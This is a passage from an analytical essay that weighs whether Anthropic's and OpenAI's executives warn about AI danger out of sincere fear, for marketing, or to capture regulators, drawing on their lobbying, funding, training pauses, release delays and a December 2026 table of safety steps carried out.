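Alexander's other main evidence is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Surveys of mostly academic researchers support this, as do the views of two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity between 10 and 50 per cent, and Yoshua Bengio turned to campaigning. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked for Google for a decade before he left in 2023 to speak freely. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried, so having a stake in one does not always lead people to predict disaster.

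This disproves the idea that companies invented the danger, but it is much weaker evidence of why their executives talk about it. An executive can be right about the danger and still bring it up mainly for commercial reasons.

Alexander also argues that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". A company trying to win over regulators and the public could have chosen a safer message than a warning that its product might kill them, and the reaction in Washington and among voters supports his view. The president treated Amodei's warning as a hoax, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on developing superintelligence, and polls found that most Americans wanted AI to move more slowly.

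Investors did not seem frightened. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and the company then raised $81 billion in the largest stock offering on record. A prospectus is poor evidence of anyone's fears, since lawyers put risks in it to protect the company from lawsuits. But Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9 per cent after the second essay, on the day the company announced that it was delaying its next model.

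That rise may reflect other news rather than show, as a cynic could argue, that caution attracts investors. According to Nolan, rumours had spread over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some experts dismissed them, but a rumoured breakthrough would still give investors a reason to buy shares. The timing of the essay does little to settle the dispute over motives either. Amodei announced the delay after the sale, so the announcement can't have helped the company raise the $81 billion, but it didn't put that money at risk.

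### What the companies lobbied for

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which suggests that the industry as a whole was not seeking regulatory capture. The bill would have favored established developers, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and so required a large safety staff, which they already had. Musk supported the bill, though he owned a developer that would have had to comply.

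Anthropic took a middle position on the bill, which both its critics and its defenders can cite. In a July 2024 letter, it asked California legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to stop the state from suing developers before any harm had occurred. It cautiously came round to the bill after legislators made many of the changes it had requested. Defenders can argue that a company hoping to capture a regulator is unlikely to have asked California not to create one. Critics can argue that a company as frightened as Anthropic says it is might have wanted the state to act before a disaster.

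Two years later Amodei was asking for an agency that could stop a training run, much more than the bill's sponsors had proposed. He can attribute the change to what AI models have learned to do since 2024. A sceptic will notice that Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI by then, and that the leading company has less to lose from a rule that keeps every company where it is.

The two companies have continued to differ over regulation. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the weaker law that California passed after the governor had vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI urged the governor to treat developers as compliant if they already followed comparable federal or European rules. Amodei also campaigned that year against a federal attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. That group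 opposes Leading the Future, a larger group that Brockman had helped fund. Spending on opposite sides of an election is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two companies are part of a single industry plot.

Karpf makes a narrower version of the capture charge that is harder to dismiss. He says Anthropic asks only for rules that give it an advantage, by making rivals adopt practices it already has. The second essay contradicts this on one point, because Anthropic wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and has so far adopted one of only 14 days. Such a wait would also delay whichever company first developed a stronger model the most. Karpf has better evidence on other points. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. A newcomer approaching the frontier would also face an agency that could block its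 training and that took advice from evaluators who had learned the job inside Anthropic.

### What slowing down has cost them

Executives can say they are afraid without giving anything up, so their companies' spending and release dates are better evidence of their motives. Anthropic listed several steps in November. It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research into making later ones more capable. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release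 of new advanced models until it had better ways of detecting misuse.

Amodei described six weeks as a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair, but the delay looks smaller given the pace METR measured. A company that has doubled its speed would have to stop for six weeks in every twelve to return to last year's rate of progress. Anthropic has postponed one stage of work on one model a single time, and its other research continues.

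The sums committed are also modest. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. For Anthropic that is about $200 million a year, or a quarter of one per cent of what it raised in November. The staff transfers are probably a bigger sacrifice for the company, because people who can train frontier models are scarce and some of its most senior ones are moving to safety. The share of computing power that goes to safety would be a better measure than either, as OpenAI's broken promise of 20 per cent showed.

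Both companies also kept releasing models during the autumn, while they were calling for restraint. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra shortly before Altman talked of a joint pause, held back version 6.1 in late September, and released version 6.2 in mid-November. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, before it paused further releases. OpenAI gave something up by withholding a finished model for safety reasons, but customers waited about seven weeks for a better one.

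OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it seemed to. Siddiqui notes that in early September heavy use of Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training frees chips to serve waiting customers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI paused for this reason, and the incidents that preceded each pause were real. OpenAI also postponed its stock listing, which Altman said would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

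On this evidence, pure marketing is the weakest of the three explanations, at least for Amodei. Regulatory capture explains some of what Anthropic wants, but it is a poor explanation for the industry's divided lobbying. Sincere fear explains most of the early record, but the companies have made only small sacrifices relative to the danger they describe.

### Sincere people and their incentives

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, writing, "I believe *he believes* the things he is saying." But he argues that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of his fear and was "not worried enough to delay going public". Alexander's evidence does not refute this criticism, since someone running a company can be honest about his fears and still make the choices Karpf objects to.

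Incentives can do this without anyone lying. A chief executive who fears AI rules out responses that would ruin the company, because a ruined company can't make AI safer. The remaining measures are compatible with growth, and over the years the executive may come to think of them as the only responsible ones. Anthropic's strategy makes this especially likely, because Amodei believes that a company can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it is ahead of them. In the second essay he admitted that leading also accelerates the field. He pointed to times when Anthropic had given up revenue or part of its lead, and wrote that its record supported the strategy overall.

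Amodei says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This may well work for practices that attract employees. A long delay in training might attract some researchers too, but the company would also lose customers to any rival that refused to copy it. The race to the top is therefore likely to work best for cheaper precautions, and Amodei's request for a law suggests that he knows it has limits.

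A critic who accepts all this can ask for arrangements that would work even if the executives' judgement were biased, without calling anyone a liar. The dispute over evaluators therefore matters more than the dispute over sincerity. A 14-day wait that Anthropic calls an experiment depends on Amodei's good faith, whereas an agency that can block a training run does not.

### Which steps had been carried out by December 2026

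| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Begun on 15 October with six METR staff, subject to redactions |
| Outside evaluators at other developers | Promised in the White House accord, with no federal law behind it |
| Limits on the rate of progress, agreed among companies or democracies | None |
| Coordination with China | An agreement to share information on AI dangers and set up a hotline for incidents, but no limits on development |
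| A wait before new models help build the next | 14 days at Anthropic, voluntarily; no law |
| Delay to Anthropic's next model | In progress, until January at least |
| Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models | In force |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Both over |
| OpenAI's shared limits on superintelligence | A proposal, with nobody named to enforce it |
| Federal legislation on Amodei's principles | None; Senate Democrats were preparing a bill |

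Anthropic has taken most of the steps it said it would take alone. The steps that require cooperation from others have barely started, and those are the ones that would slow the whole field instead of a single company. The accord does not limit how fast companies can develop AI, and the hotline will help only after something has gone wrong.

Anthropic had to judge in January 2027 whether its safety work had gone well enough to begin training, and had said it would extend the delay if not. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, would take control in January, but any law they passed on the pace of AI development would still need Trump's signature.
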